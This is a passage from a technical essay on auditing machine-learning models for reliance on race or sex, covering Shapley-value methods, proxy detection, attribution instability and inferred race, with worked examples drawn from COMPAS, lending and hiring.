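A false positive is a defendant whom COMPAS rated high risk but who was not arrested again. The last row averages over all defendants, including those who were rearrested and so could not be false positives. When Mase and colleagues looked only at defendants who were not rearrested, they found a stronger disadvantage for Black defendants. In the full sample, though, race raised the expected false-positive rate for a few White defendants and lowered it for a few Black ones.

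A gap in false positive rates doesn't settle whether the score is fair. If rearrest rates differ between two groups but high-risk ratings are correct equally often in both, the groups can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates, except in trivial cases. ProPublica and its critics disagreed about which of these equalities matters.

Mase and colleagues measured uncertainty with a Bayesian bootstrap. They gave every defendant a random weight and recalculated the credits, repeating this 1,000 times. They did this for the outcome minus the prediction, so the intervals don't apply to the headline figures of 0.067 and −0.101. In the later version, they report that the mean credit to race was significantly negative for Black defendants and significantly positive for White defendants, among both men and women. Credits for individual defendants were more uncertain than these means.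 None of the intervals accounts for features missing from the data.

### The indirect influence debate

Kumar and colleagues use the name "indirect influence" for the debate over whether a feature the model doesn't use should get credit. Deleting such a feature wouldn't change any output, which suggests that it deserves none. But it may be closely related to a feature the model does use.

In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) argue that an audit has to detect this second kind of influence. Their main example is redlining, in which lenders left race out of their decisions but used zip codes that revealed it, so a test of the race input alone would find nothing wrong.

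Their own test doesn't use Shapley values. To remove the influence of sex from lifting ability, for example, it gives a man and a woman the same lifting score if they rank equally high within their own sex. It makes similar changes to the other columns until none of them predicts sex, then runs the model again. For a decision tree that predicted income from census data, randomising the race column alone changed almost none of the predictions, while removing information about race from the other columns changed 8% of the predictions.

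Adler and colleagues also want an audit to ignore differences between groups that the model doesn't use. Their test does this by checking whether the model's outputs change. The test can't be applied to COMPAS without access to the formula, which is a practical reason to use cohort Shapley.

Mase and colleagues also think it is essential that an unused attribute can receive credit. Otherwise, an auditor using the method would clear any lender that deletes the race column. They accept that this credit would be useless as advice to a loan applicant, since changing an unused feature can't change the decision.

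Merrick and Taly, however, consider such credit misleading because it doesn't reflect how the model works. A defence lawyer who read 0.067 as the amount COMPAS adds to a defendant's risk for being Black would be misdescribing the software.

Auditors have good reason to calculate the credit for race because it can help them detect redlining. But the credit can't establish that redlining occurred, as the example of the moving company that hires good lifters showed. An auditor still has to find out which features produce the association between race and the score, and whether their use is justified.

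The COMPAS paper is inconsistent about what credit for race shows. Its abstract says the method identifies how far people were "adversely or beneficially affected by their value of a protected attribute". Its conclusion says that cohort Shapley doesn't address whether a defendant would have received a different prediction if their race had been different. The conclusion is right, because the credit is evidence of reliance in only one of its four meanings, association.

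### What the 0.067 measures

The mean credits to all five features add up to 0.098 for Black defendants and −0.148 for White defendants. Each sum equals the group's share of high-risk predictions minus the share in the whole sample. It is also the credit race would get if it were the only feature in the game. Adding the other four features reduced race's credit for Black defendants from 0.098 to 0.067.

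The 0.067 mixes the raw difference between groups with differences among people who match on some or all of those four features, so it is not the gap that remains after accounting for all four. Race joins first in one fifth of the orders, where it gets the full 0.098. In the other orders, one to four features are already known, and race gets about 0.059 on average.

To compare otherwise similar defendants, an auditor should therefore calculate the step in which race is added last. Even that step compares Black defendants with a cohort that includes them, so it is smaller than the direct difference between matched Black and White defendants.

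### How the choice of columns changes the credit

Suppose a different score rates defendants as high risk only if they have several prior arrests and no job. It never receives race. There are 200 defendants:

| | Several arrests, no job | Several arrests, job | Few arrests, no job | Few arrests, job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 35 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| White | 25 | 5 | 25 | 45 |

Take a Black defendant with several arrests and no job. The effect of learning this person's race depends on what the auditor already knows:

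- **Nothing.** The expected prediction rises from 0.30 to 0.35, so race adds 0.05.
- **Several arrests.** The expected prediction falls from 0.60 to 0.50, so race adds −0.10.
- **No job.** The expected prediction rises from 0.60 to 0.70, so race adds 0.10.
- **Both.** The prediction is already certain to be 1, so race adds nothing.

The credit to race therefore depends on which columns the auditor includes:

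| Columns in the game | Calculation | Credit to race |
|---|---|---|
| Race | $0.05$ | 0.05 |
| Race, arrests | $(0.05-0.10)/2$ | −0.025 |
| Race, employment | $(0.05+0.10)/2$ | 0.075 |
| Race, arrests, employment | $(2\times0.05-0.10+0.10+2\times0)/6$ | 0.017 |

Adding arrests to a comparison that includes only race makes the credit for race negative, and then adding employment makes it positive again. The score, the defendant and the population stay the same throughout. All four credits are correct answers to different questions. An auditor who reports only one of them should explain why the columns used to compute it belong in the comparison.

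Exact copies of a feature dilute its credit, as earlier examples showed, and they can even cancel it. Kumar and colleagues consider a sensitive feature $B$, another feature $A$, and a non-sensitive feature that always matches $B$. Write $\Delta(B,S)$ for the change in value when $B$ joins the features in $S$. Adding the matching feature changes the credit to $B$ from

$$\tfrac12\Delta(B,\emptyset)+\tfrac12\Delta(B,A)\quad\text{to}\quad\tfrac13\Delta(B,\emptyset)+\tfrac16\Delta(B,A)$$

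In the example with race and arrests, these changes are 0.05 and −0.10. Adding a column that exactly matches race would move its credit from −0.025 to zero. Kumar and colleagues conclude that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore give different results.

### What the COMPAS records leave out

Missing variables are a serious problem for the COMPAS study. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) points out that COMPAS draws on 137 variables from a questionnaire. Rudin, Wang and Coker's own data included none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. If race is related to those answers, it can receive credit for information that COMPAS gets from them. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that including a missing variable could change the size or even the sign of their results.

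Coarse age bands could have a similar effect. Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct how the general COMPAS score depends on age. In their formula, age lowers the raw score by about 0.82 between ages 25 and 45, nearly half its total effect between 18 and 70. The cohort Shapley analysis treats everyone in that band as the same age. If the Black defendants in the band are younger than the White ones, race will get some of the credit that belongs to age.

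After subtracting their estimate of the age component, Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race, but they warn that only its designers could verify the assumptions they made about the formula. Even if their conclusion is right, race can still receive positive cohort Shapley credit, because it can help predict a score through its correlation with age or questionnaire answers without being an input.

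Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, try to separate the causal routes behind the association. They distinguish direct and indirect effects of race from a "spurious" effect, which comes from variables that influence both race and the score. Birthplace is their example of such a variable. Because the data often can't determine these effects exactly, they calculate ranges of possible values, using causal graphs that fit both the data and their background knowledge.

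For COMPAS, Rho and colleagues report a positive spurious effect for Black defendants compared with everyone else. This would help explain why race predicts the score, but it doesn't show that race itself changes the score. The result also depends on the graphs they allowed, and cohort Shapley can't be used to check it because that method uses only the associations in the records.

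## Why a low or zero score does not clear a model

Cohort Shapley assigned credit to race in a risk score that never received race. Conversely, a model whose decisions closely follow race can get a score of zero for it. Marginal Shapley always gives a score of zero to an attribute that is not an input, as it did for the bank that lent only in white postcodes. The score stays zero even if an auditor adds a race column to the data, so it carries no information about proxies.

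### A zero from both versions

Switching to the conditional version does not always help. *Beyond Demographic Parity* gives the example of a linear model $f=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1$ and a prohibited attribute $Z$ that always equals $x_1^2$. The model ignores $Z$, so the marginal score for $Z$ is zero. If $x_1$ averages zero, the earlier formula for one used and one ignored feature gives $Z$ a conditional credit of

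$$\phi_Z=\tfrac{\beta_1}{2}\,E[X_1\mid Z=z]$$

Now let $x_1$ take the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and let the model's score equal $x_1$. Suppose the firm accepts anyone who scores above 1.5.

| $x_1$ | Group ($Z=x_1^2$) | Score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | −2 | No |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Yes |

The positive and negative scores in each group cancel, so $E[X_1\mid Z=z]$ is zero and $Z$ gets a conditional score of zero for everyone. Yet the firm accepts half of one group and nobody from the other.

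The conditional version does not detect this because it compares average outputs, and these groups differ only in the spread of their scores. An auditor who knows the cut-off can catch the problem by explaining the decision instead of the score. The acceptance rate is 25% overall, 50% in group 4 and 0% in group 1, so $Z$ gets a conditional value of 0.125 in group 4 and −0.125 in group 1, although its marginal value is still zero.

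*Beyond Demographic Parity* also proves that a score of zero for everyone does mean that a model's outputs are independent of the attribute if the model is linear, the attribute is one of its inputs and all the features are independent. But independent features can't act as proxies for one another, so this guarantee doesn't apply to data that contains proxies for the attribute.

### Predicting the attribute from the attributions

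The remedy in *Beyond Demographic Parity* is to look at the scores of the other features. A model satisfies "equal treatment", in its definition, if the Shapley values are statistically independent of the prohibited attribute. The test works as follows:

1. Calculate Shapley values for people who were not in the model's training data.
2. Train a second model, the Equal Treatment Inspector, to predict each person's group from those values.
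3. Try the inspector on new people and measure its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5.

If the Shapley values are independent of the attribute, every inspector has an AUC of exactly 0.5. A result clearly different from 0.5 therefore rules out equal treatment. The test doesn't require data on who later repaid a loan or did well in a job, so Mougan Navarro (2025) proposes it for checking models already in use in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*.

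Equal treatment is stricter than demographic parity, which requires only that the model's outputs be independent of the attribute. The outputs are the sum of the Shapley values plus a constant, so if the Shapley values are independent of the attribute, the outputs must be too. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a model adds two features. The first averages −2 in one group and 2 in the other, and the second does the opposite. If the totals have the same distribution in both groups, the model satisfies demographic parity. But the marginal credit to the first feature still averages −2 in one group and 2 in the other, so an inspector can easily tell the groups apart. The published calculation subtracts each group's own average, which makes the difference look smaller than it is. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes such cases as opposite biases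 that cancel out in the final predictions.

In simulations, the inspector distinguished a model that used a proxy from one that ignored it. *Beyond Demographic Parity* describes 10,000 simulated people with three features, the third correlated with the attribute. The inspector's AUC rose with that correlation when the outcome depended on all three features, but stayed near 0.5 when the outcome depended only on the first two. In the second case, an inspector given the raw data wrongly flagged the model.

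On US census data, the inspector predicted race better from the Shapley values than from the model's income predictions, and education contributed most. That comparison is weaker evidence because each prediction is the sum of its Shapley values. An ideal inspector given the separate values can never do worse than one given only their sum, whatever the model does.

### What passing and failing mean

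A model can pass the equal treatment test and still use a proxy in every decision. The bank described earlier approves half of each racial group by lending to people in white postcodes who want a loan and people in black postcodes who don't. Every approved applicant gets marginal values of 0.25 for postcode and 0.25 for wanting a loan, and every rejected applicant gets −0.25 for each. The values therefore have the same distribution in both groups, so no inspector can score above 0.5.

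A model can also pass because the inspector is weak. In the squared example, the Shapley values for $x_1$ are −1 or 1 in one group and −2 or 2 in the other. The main experiments used logistic regression as the inspector. With a single input, its prediction can only rise or only fall as that input increases, so its AUC here is 0.5. A decision tree would separate the groups perfectly. An auditor should therefore try several kinds of inspector before reporting a pass.

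If the model receives the prohibited attribute, the auditor should also show the inspector that attribute's Shapley value, which the published version leaves out. Without that value, a model that added a fixed bonus for men to an otherwise neutral score would pass, because the remaining values would have no relation to sex.

Failing the test doesn't show that the model did anything wrong. In a linear model, marginal values only shift and rescale the features, so the inspector is in effect predicting sex from the features that the model uses. The moving company would fail for hiring on lifting ability, even if the job required it. The company applies the same formula to everyone, and the difference is in what men and women can lift, so Ferrara goes too far in writing that an inspector that beats chance proves that the model treats groups differently.

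The AUC also doesn't measure how much a proxy affects the scores. Suppose a score equals lifting ability plus 0.001 for applicants with the title Mr. The Shapley value for title is tiny, but an inspector could tell every applicant's sex from its sign and so reach an AUC of 1. An auditor who finds a high AUC still has to check how much the feature responsible for it changes the scores.

### Zero for every real person

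The zero scores discussed so far came from models that ignore the attribute. According to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025), the marginal version can also give a feature that the model uses a score of zero for every person in the data. In the paper's main example, the real data form a ring when plotted on two features. The marginal version also uses the model's outputs at points off the ring, and these cancel out the effect of one of the features on its score.

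A smaller example works in the same way. Suppose a lender's customers come from three ethnic groups of equal size. Everyone in groups A and B lives in the city, and everyone in group C lives in the countryside. The model receives ethnic group and region and gives these scores:

| Ethnic group | City | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.0 (never occurs) |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 (never occurs) |
| C | 0.5 (never occurs) | 0.5 |

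The average score of real customers is 0.5. Take someone from group A, who scores 0.6.

- **Ethnic group joins first.** The calculation labels everyone as group A and leaves their regions unchanged. Two thirds of customers live in the city, so the average becomes 0.4 and ethnic group gets −0.1.
- **Region joins first.** The calculation moves everyone to the city, where the average over the three groups is 0.5. Adding ethnic group then raises it to 0.6, so ethnic group gets 0.1.

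The two credits average to zero. For group B the signs are reversed, and for group C both credits are zero. Ethnic group therefore gets a marginal score of zero for every customer, although the model scores group A 0.2 higher than group B in the same city. Region gets 0.1 for group A and −0.1 for group B, so the attributions would make region appear to explain a difference between two groups who live in the same place. The same can happen with a two-valued attribute such as sex if the model has more than two features.

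An exact zero of this kind is unlikely to arise by chance, but developers can deliberately build models and reports that hide reliance on an attribute.

### Shuffling the columns

Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that the zeros can't continue if the auditor looks beyond real customers. They define the extended support, which in this example is all six cells of the table. In general, it contains every combination of values that the features take separately. Their theorem concerns the marginal score $\phi_i(x)$ of feature $i$ at a point $x$:

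$$\phi_i(x)=0\ \text{ for every } x \text{ in the extended support}$$

holds if and only if changing feature $i$ never changes the model's output anywhere in the extended support. In the example, ethnic group gets −0.3 for a customer from group A in the countryside and 0.3 for one from group B, which reveals that the model uses it.

The theorem leads to a simple change in procedure. The auditor first shuffles each column of the data separately, which breaks the relations between features. The auditor then calculates attributions for the model's outputs on the shuffled rows, using the same rows as background data, and averages each feature's absolute scores. With a large sample, ethnic group would get a global score of about 0.067 in the example instead of zero.

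Small scores are harder to interpret than exact zeros. Suppose a model has $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, and one feature has a global score of at most $\epsilon$ on the shuffled data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that some function $g$ that ignores this feature then satisfies

$$E\bigl[(f(X^*)-g(X^*))^2\bigr]<d^2\epsilon$$

where $X^*$ is a shuffled row. This is a weak guarantee for most models. A function that always returns 0.5 already has an average squared error of at most 0.25, so with ten features the bound tells the auditor something only if the score is below 0.0025. With 30 features, it has to be below about 0.0003. The error is also an average over shuffled rows, and realistic people may be a small share of those.

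A similar result holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for sampling error, even if its scores are poor approximations of the true Shapley values. But the proof relies on KernelSHAP being an ordinary weighted regression, so it doesn't cover the zeros that the SHAP package assigns when it keeps only the top ten features.

Shuffling is open to the same objection as marginal values, that they depend on impossible inputs, since a nonzero score may now come entirely from combinations that never occur. It doesn't help with proxies either, because a race column that the model never receives still scores zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also say that there are better ways to decide whether a feature can be dropped, and they offer their method for people who already rely on SHAP.

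### How the attribute is recorded

A firm chooses how to record an attribute before training a model, and that choice can change the attribute's score. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, trained models on census records from Virginia to predict who earned more than $50,000. When they grouped ages into ranges, age's rank among the features changed by as many as 20 places for some people. When age had been a person's most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. Using fewer ranges generally lowered age's score.

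They tried something similar with race. When they replaced the race categories with one group and "everyone else", the average score for race fell, whichever group they singled out. They also report that merging the White category with the Asian or Black category could bring the race score close to zero.

These sensitivity tests used a newly trained model for each way of recording the data, so the lower scores may be accurate. If age is recorded only as under 50 or not, a model can't use the difference between 30 and 40, so it may really depend less on age. The risk for an auditor is that other features still carry the information the firm removed. If the firm merges White and Black applicants into one category, the race column can't distinguish them, but postcode still might.

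Software often splits an attribute into several yes-or-no columns, which can also produce a misleading zero. If one column records whether an applicant is a man and another whether the applicant is a woman, a model can decide on sex alone using only one of them, and the other then gets a marginal score of zero. Hwang and colleagues add up the scores of all the columns that represent race. An auditor should likewise add up each person's scores across an attribute's columns before taking absolute values.

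A global score, which can hide large effects on individuals, also shrinks when a group is small. Suppose a model subtracts an amount $D$ from the score of everyone in a group that makes up a share $m$ of applicants, and otherwise ignores group membership. Members get a marginal value of $-(1-m)D$ and everyone else gets $mD$, so the average absolute value is

$$2m(1-m)D$$

For a group that makes up 3% of applicants, this is about 6% of the penalty that its members face.

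### A race score of 0.010

*FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) reports a low SHAP score for race alongside a large gap in predictions between racial groups. The tool trains a small neural network on a dataset and tests it for unfairness. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income from the 1994 US census, race got a global SHAP score of 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education and 0.690 for age. But the demographic parity ratio for race was 0.564, meaning the network predicted a high income for one group little more than half as often as for the other.

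Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari conclude that race influences the predictions through correlated features, which they call proxy discrimination. The two numbers fit that explanation, and they show that a low score for race doesn't rule out a large racial gap. But they don't show which features produce the gap or whether those features stand in for race. Education could contribute to the gap simply because it predicts income and differs between racial groups.

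Race was an input to this network, so an auditor could change the recorded race and see how the output changes. The tool runs a similar test, which flagged 96% of the people examined, but it varies age, race, sex and native country together, so the result doesn't show how much is due to race. The tool also divides each attribute into two groups at a fixed cut-off, which its developers say doesn't suit attributes with several categories. The network is the tool's own, and a lender's model trained on the same data could behave differently.

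### Scores that change when a firm retrains

A low score can be correct for one version of a model but no longer hold after the model is retrained. Suppose age and years of work experience are strongly correlated and predict the outcome equally well. Training might produce a model that relies mostly on experience in one run and mostly on age in another. Age would then get a low score in an audit of the first model and a high score in an audit of the second.

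Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have all of these properties:

- It agrees with the attributions of each trained model.
- It stays the same when the firm retrains.
- It puts every pair of features in order.

The proof is only a few lines long. If one model ranks age above experience and another ranks experience above age, no single fixed ranking can match both. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the theorem.

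Their best-known claim, that the ranking of two correlated features is a coin flip, needs stronger assumptions. The features have to be interchangeable, meaning that swapping them changes neither the distribution of the data nor the behaviour of the training algorithm, and training has to vary from run to run. Each feature is then equally likely to rank first, so two retrained models disagree on the order half the time.

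Some real features come close to this. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on a breast cancer dataset in which the perimeter and area of tumour cells had a correlation of 0.98. The ranking of these two features differed in 48% of comparisons between models. The ranking of another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, differed in only 2%, because one feature was clearly more useful. In Lending Club data, none of the three correlated pairs had an unstable ranking.

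It is less clear how much two features' true effects must differ before their ranking becomes stable. At a correlation of 0.9, the ranking changed 48% of the time in one experiment when the effects differed by 0.2, but it never changed in another.

The variation between runs usually comes from random sampling of rows or columns during training. When Caraker and colleagues turned this sampling off and kept the data the same, all 50 models gave identical rankings. Training on different subsets of the data made the rankings unstable again, so a firm that updates its data can't avoid the problem by fixing the random seed.

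### How common the instability is

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 models on each. They counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10% of the models differed from the majority in how they ranked at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. By this measure, 52 datasets, or 68%, were unstable. Among datasets with at least 20 features, the figure was 93%.

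These figures don't mean that most rankings are unreliable, because a dataset counts if it has even one unstable pair, and datasets with more features have more pairs. The survey also left out weakly correlated pairs, which can swap places too if they are about equally important, so it can't show how much of the instability comes from correlation. The datasets came mostly from a collection for testing machine-learning methods, and firms' own data may differ.

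In a lending simulation, Caraker and colleagues created 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 refused applicants, 43% would have received a different main reason for the refusal depending on which model the lender used.

### An unstable procedure or a wrong explanation

The attributions can still be correct for a particular model. If the deployed model relies on experience and ignores age, a marginal score of zero for age is correct, even if the next model relies on age. Caraker and colleagues likewise write that a ranking from one model "is not wrong" but can't be replicated.

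They go further on fairness audits, calling them "provably unreliable" for correlated features. Their theorem considers an audit that flags a proxy if it ranks above a similar but harmless feature. Under their assumptions, the result of that audit is a coin flip across retrained models. But an auditor who wants to know whether the deployed model responds to age at all doesn't need to rank features, and can get the same answer every time by testing that model.

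A change in ranking can also be large or trivial. Suppose a linear model uses only one of two features with a correlation of 0.99, and retraining switches it to the other. The first feature's share falls from 100% to zero in a global chart of marginal values, but only from 51% to 49% in a chart of conditional values. Although the ranking reverses in both, only the marginal chart would change an auditor's conclusion.

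Caraker and colleagues say that conditional values don't solve the problem when two features have equal effects. This is true of the ranking, but their experiment doesn't show how conditional values behave, because it used the SHAP package's interventional mode, which computes marginal values.

### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models in the same way and averaging their global scores, a method they call DASH. Interchangeable features then get roughly equal scores, and the auditor reports them as tied. In simulations, averaging over 25 models reduced changes in ranking to below 1%. With 25 models, the order of the two breast cancer features still changed 30% of the time. It stopped changing with 50, but Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models, so they may have been comparing the full set with itself.

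Averaging scores across retrained models describes the training procedure, but only the deployed model affects applicants. Suppose sex has a global score of 0.5 in the deployed model and zero in 24 retrained versions, which rely on a correlated feature instead. The average across all 25 is 0.02, low enough for a reader to conclude that sex hardly matters. An auditor should report the deployed model's own scores and use the retrained models to estimate how likely the next version is to behave differently.

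## Choosing tests that match the audit question

An auditor who says a model relies on sex could mean direct use, proxy use, association or an indirect effect. Each test detects only some of these. The table shows what each test can establish about a prohibited attribute and how it typically fails.

| Claim | Marginal Shapley | Conditional Shapley | Causal Shapley | Changing inputs | Comparing group outcomes |
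|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Yes, if nonzero. Misses effects that cancel | No. False alarm if an ignored attribute is related to a used feature | Direct part only. Misses effects that cancel | Yes. Misses combinations nobody tried | No. False alarm if other features differ between groups |
| Proxy use | No. Misses every proxy if the model ignores the attribute | A hint. False alarm from weakly related features | A hint. Misses proxies linked only by a common cause | Yes, if the auditor changes the right features together. Misses unlisted proxies | A hint. Misses proxy use that cancels within a group |
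| Association | No. Zero for any ignored attribute | Usually. Misses differences in spread; false alarm from collider bias | No. Misses common causes | No. Zero for any ignored attribute | Yes. False alarm from chance in small groups |
| Indirect effect | No. Leaves other features unchanged | A hint. False alarm from common causes | Yes, if the graph is right. False alarm from a wrong arrow | No. Leaves other features unchanged | A hint. False alarm from common causes |

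The simplest tests for direct use and association are also the strongest. An auditor who can run the model should test for direct use by changing the attribute and checking whether the output changes. To test for association, an auditor who has the model's decisions should compare them between groups. Shapley values are more useful for working out which features connect the attribute to the outcome.

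### One hiring model, five tests

Suppose the moving company adopts a new rule. Applicants get 50 points for lifting well and 50 for an acceptable work history, and the company hires anyone who scores 100. A career break makes anyone's history unacceptable, and part-time work makes a history unacceptable only for women. The auditor can run the model but can't see this rule.

There are 200 applicants. Everyone who took a career break has also worked part-time, and nobody else has.

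| | Lifts well, no break | Lifts badly, no break | Lifts well, break | Lifts badly, break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Men | 54 | 36 | 6 | 4 |

The auditor swaps the recorded sex of all 200 applicants, leaving their other data unchanged, and no score changes. The model still uses sex directly, because it applies an extra condition to women. That condition affects only people who worked part-time without a career break, and no such person applied.

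If the auditor computes marginal Shapley values on data shuffled with the column-shuffling procedure described earlier, sex gets an average absolute value of 5.25 points. The largest values, 14.25 points in either direction, belong to rows with part-time work and no career break. The auditor can then test that combination directly and find that a man who lifts well scores 100, while a woman with the same record scores 50. The model therefore uses sex, although this made no difference to any of the 200 decisions.

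An auditor can compare marginal and conditional values. Suppose a woman who lifts well but had a career break scores 50, and the average is 60. Career breaks and part-time work always occur together in the data, so the auditor combines them into one feature, work history.

| | Sex | Lifting ability | Work history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | +25 | −35 |
| Conditional | −7.3 | +28.7 | −31.4 |

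Combining the two columns reduces the marginal value of sex to zero, because the calculation no longer creates people with part-time work and no break. An auditor who combined them from the start would have missed the model's direct use of sex.

The conditional value for sex shows that another feature in the model is related to sex. Since the score is a sum of two parts, the auditor can calculate how much of the credit to sex comes from each. Work history accounts for about 73%, which makes it the more likely proxy, and lifting ability accounts for the rest.

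**Neutralise the suspected proxies together.** The auditor edits the applicants' records and runs the model again.

| Edit | Women hired | Men hired | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 54% | 0.37 |
| Remove career breaks | 20% | 60% | 0.33 |
| Remove part-time work | 20% | 54% | 0.37 |
| Remove both | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |

Removing part-time work alone changes nothing, and removing career breaks alone helps only men, but removing both doubles the hiring rate for women. An auditor who tested one column at a time could conclude that work history has nothing to do with women's low hiring rate.

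Comparing group outcomes shows a gap in hiring rates of 34 percentage points. Neutralising work history reduces it to 20 points, which come from lifting ability. The ratio of the groups' hiring rates is then 0.67, still below 0.8, the traditional warning level in US hiring guidelines. The company would have to justify its use of each feature separately, and it might succeed with only one.

### Other patterns of results

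If the marginal Shapley value for sex is large and the conditional value is much smaller, the model may use sex to offset a difference in another feature. For example, it may give women bonus points that make up for lower lifting scores. Men and women could then be hired at equal rates even though sex changes individual decisions.

If both values are zero but hiring rates still differ, the groups' scores may differ only in spread. Explaining the hiring decision should reveal this.

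A model can pass every test and still discriminate within subgroups. The bank whose treatment of people who wanted loans depended on their postcode approved both racial groups at the same rate. Comparing the racial groups separately among applicants who wanted a loan and among those who didn't would have exposed the rule. An auditor should therefore repeat the group comparison within subgroups, though with many subgroups some gaps will appear by chance.

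### Neutralising features one decision at a time

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) presents a tool that applies the neutralising step to individual decisions. The tool sets the protected features to the advantaged group's values, runs the model again and flags the decision if the outcome changes. On the Adult income data, it flagged 8.0% of decisions. In 0.9% of decisions, using the advantaged group's values changed an unfavourable outcome to a favourable one.

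The main result is an AUC of 0.963 for identifying decisions that the protected attributes changed, compared with 0.672 for flagging everyone in a disadvantaged group and 0.883 for flagging the decisions closest to the cut-off. But Barach defines a changed decision as one that flips under this same intervention, so the tool's two runs of the model already produce the full list of flips. The AUC measures only how well the size of the score change ranks decisions that those runs have already classified.

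The same problem affects the claim that reviewing 5% of decisions would find 55% of the harmed people. A reviewer could examine the 0.9% directly, without using the ranking.

The paper calls the features it neutralises proxies, but in both experiments they were columns recording sex, race or age group, so the experiments tested direct use of those attributes. Correcting every flagged decision on the Adult data raised the ratio of women's to men's favourable outcomes from 0.078 to 0.449. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features such as education and working hours, which the tool had treated as merit. That gap is the paper's most useful finding because it shows how much an audit can miss if it neutralises only the obvious columns.

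The explanations attached to flags also need checking. For one rejected person, neutralising the protected features raised the score by 38.1 points, but the contributions listed for sex, age and race, which come from a linear approximation of the model, add up to only 21.5.

Attribution scores can be a poor guide to which decisions would flip. An earlier version of the tool ranked decisions by the protected features' share of the total attribution, and that share predicted flips with an AUC of 0.265, worse than guessing. The share doesn't measure how close someone is to the cut-off, so a large share doesn't matter if they are far below it, and a small one can decide the outcome if they are close.

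### Finding the proxies to neutralise

The auditor still has to decide which features to neutralise. Measures of proxy capacity, such as Sharma's one-way test, can help by showing how well a feature reveals group membership. In the moving company's data, 50 of the 60 applicants with a career break are women, or 83%. Half of the women had a break, compared with a tenth of the men, so a break is five times as common among women. This ratio measures how strongly a break indicates that an applicant is a woman. The ratio for lifting badly is only 1.5.

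Whether this makes work history a proxy depends on the required strength. A threshold of 3, which Sharma describes as conventional for evidence worth reporting, flags work history but not lifting ability. A threshold of 19 flags neither. Auditors should report the measured strength as well as the verdict.

The main argument for this test is that averages can hide rare proxies. In one of Sharma's simulations, only 1% of people shared a certain feature value and 92% of them belonged to one group, yet the correlation between the feature and the group was only 0.19. A common value can contribute more to a measure of overall dependence than a rare but revealing one. On the Adult data, for example, mutual information, one such measure, ranked being born in the United States above being born in China, India or Vietnam as an indicator of Asian or Pacific Islander race.

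These results are good evidence that the test finds revealing values. But the test checks one feature at a time, so it can miss proxies that several features form together.

Sharma also proposes a way to keep a flagged feature while reducing its proxy capacity. A second model calculates a correction from the other features and adds it to the flagged one:

$$x_{\text{adjusted}}=x_{\text{proxy}}+g(x_{\text{other}})$$

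In simulations where the flagged features were strong predictors, the adjusted features passed the test and kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that removing the feature would have lost. I am not convinced the adjustment removes the proxy. The hiring or lending model also receives the other features, so if it is flexible enough, it could learn $g$, subtract it and recover the original values. An auditor should test the final model's outputs as well as the adjusted feature.

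Sonna and Grastien's logic-based method does consider several features together. To judge fairness, it needs a mapping that matches each sufficient set of facts for men to an equivalent set for women. For the moving company, someone would have to decide what in a man's record is equivalent to a woman's career break, a choice that can't be determined from the data. Sonna and Grastien demonstrate the method on examples from one German credit dataset, so there is little evidence yet about how it would perform in an audit.

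### When the auditor has to infer race

Lenders in the United States generally may not collect applicants' race for loans other than mortgages, so auditors often estimate it from surnames, addresses and sometimes first names. Tests that only change a model's inputs don't need these estimates, but conditional Shapley values, proxy tests and comparisons between groups do.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared such estimates of race with the race reported by 1.85 million North Carolina voters. Of the people the method labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black and 22% White. It also labelled nearly a third of Black voters as White.

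These mistakes mix the groups together. If $\beta_k$ is the average outcome for people who really belong to group $k$, and $n_{k\to j}$ of them receive the label $j$, then the average outcome for everyone labelled $j$ is

$$\tilde\beta_j=\frac{\sum_k n_{k\to j}\,\beta_k}{\sum_k n_{k\to j}}$$

so each estimate moves towards the averages of the groups mixed into it. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and gender. With self-reported race, the premium was about $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters. Mixing alone would reduce the gap to $1.71.

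The measured gap with inferred race was $3.42. The inference method is more likely to label people Black if they live in mostly Black areas, so the label partly measures where someone lives, and premiums tend to be higher in those areas. After adjusting for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74). These data may exaggerate the error because location matters so much in them, whereas individual premiums would also depend on things like driving records.

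Inferring race from addresses is especially awkward in an audit of postcodes, because the inferred race will be related to postcode by construction. Both conditional Shapley values and proxy tests may therefore exaggerate the connection. Errors in the estimates can also understate it. Sharma points out that uncertain estimates make groups look less concentrated than they are, and suggests lowering the threshold for flagging a proxy. Where possible, the auditor should check the estimates against a sample of people who have reported their race.

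### Swapping names in language models

A language model that screens résumés has no column for race or sex, but it may infer either from a name, a school or the wording. Changing the name is the closest equivalent to changing the attribute alone.

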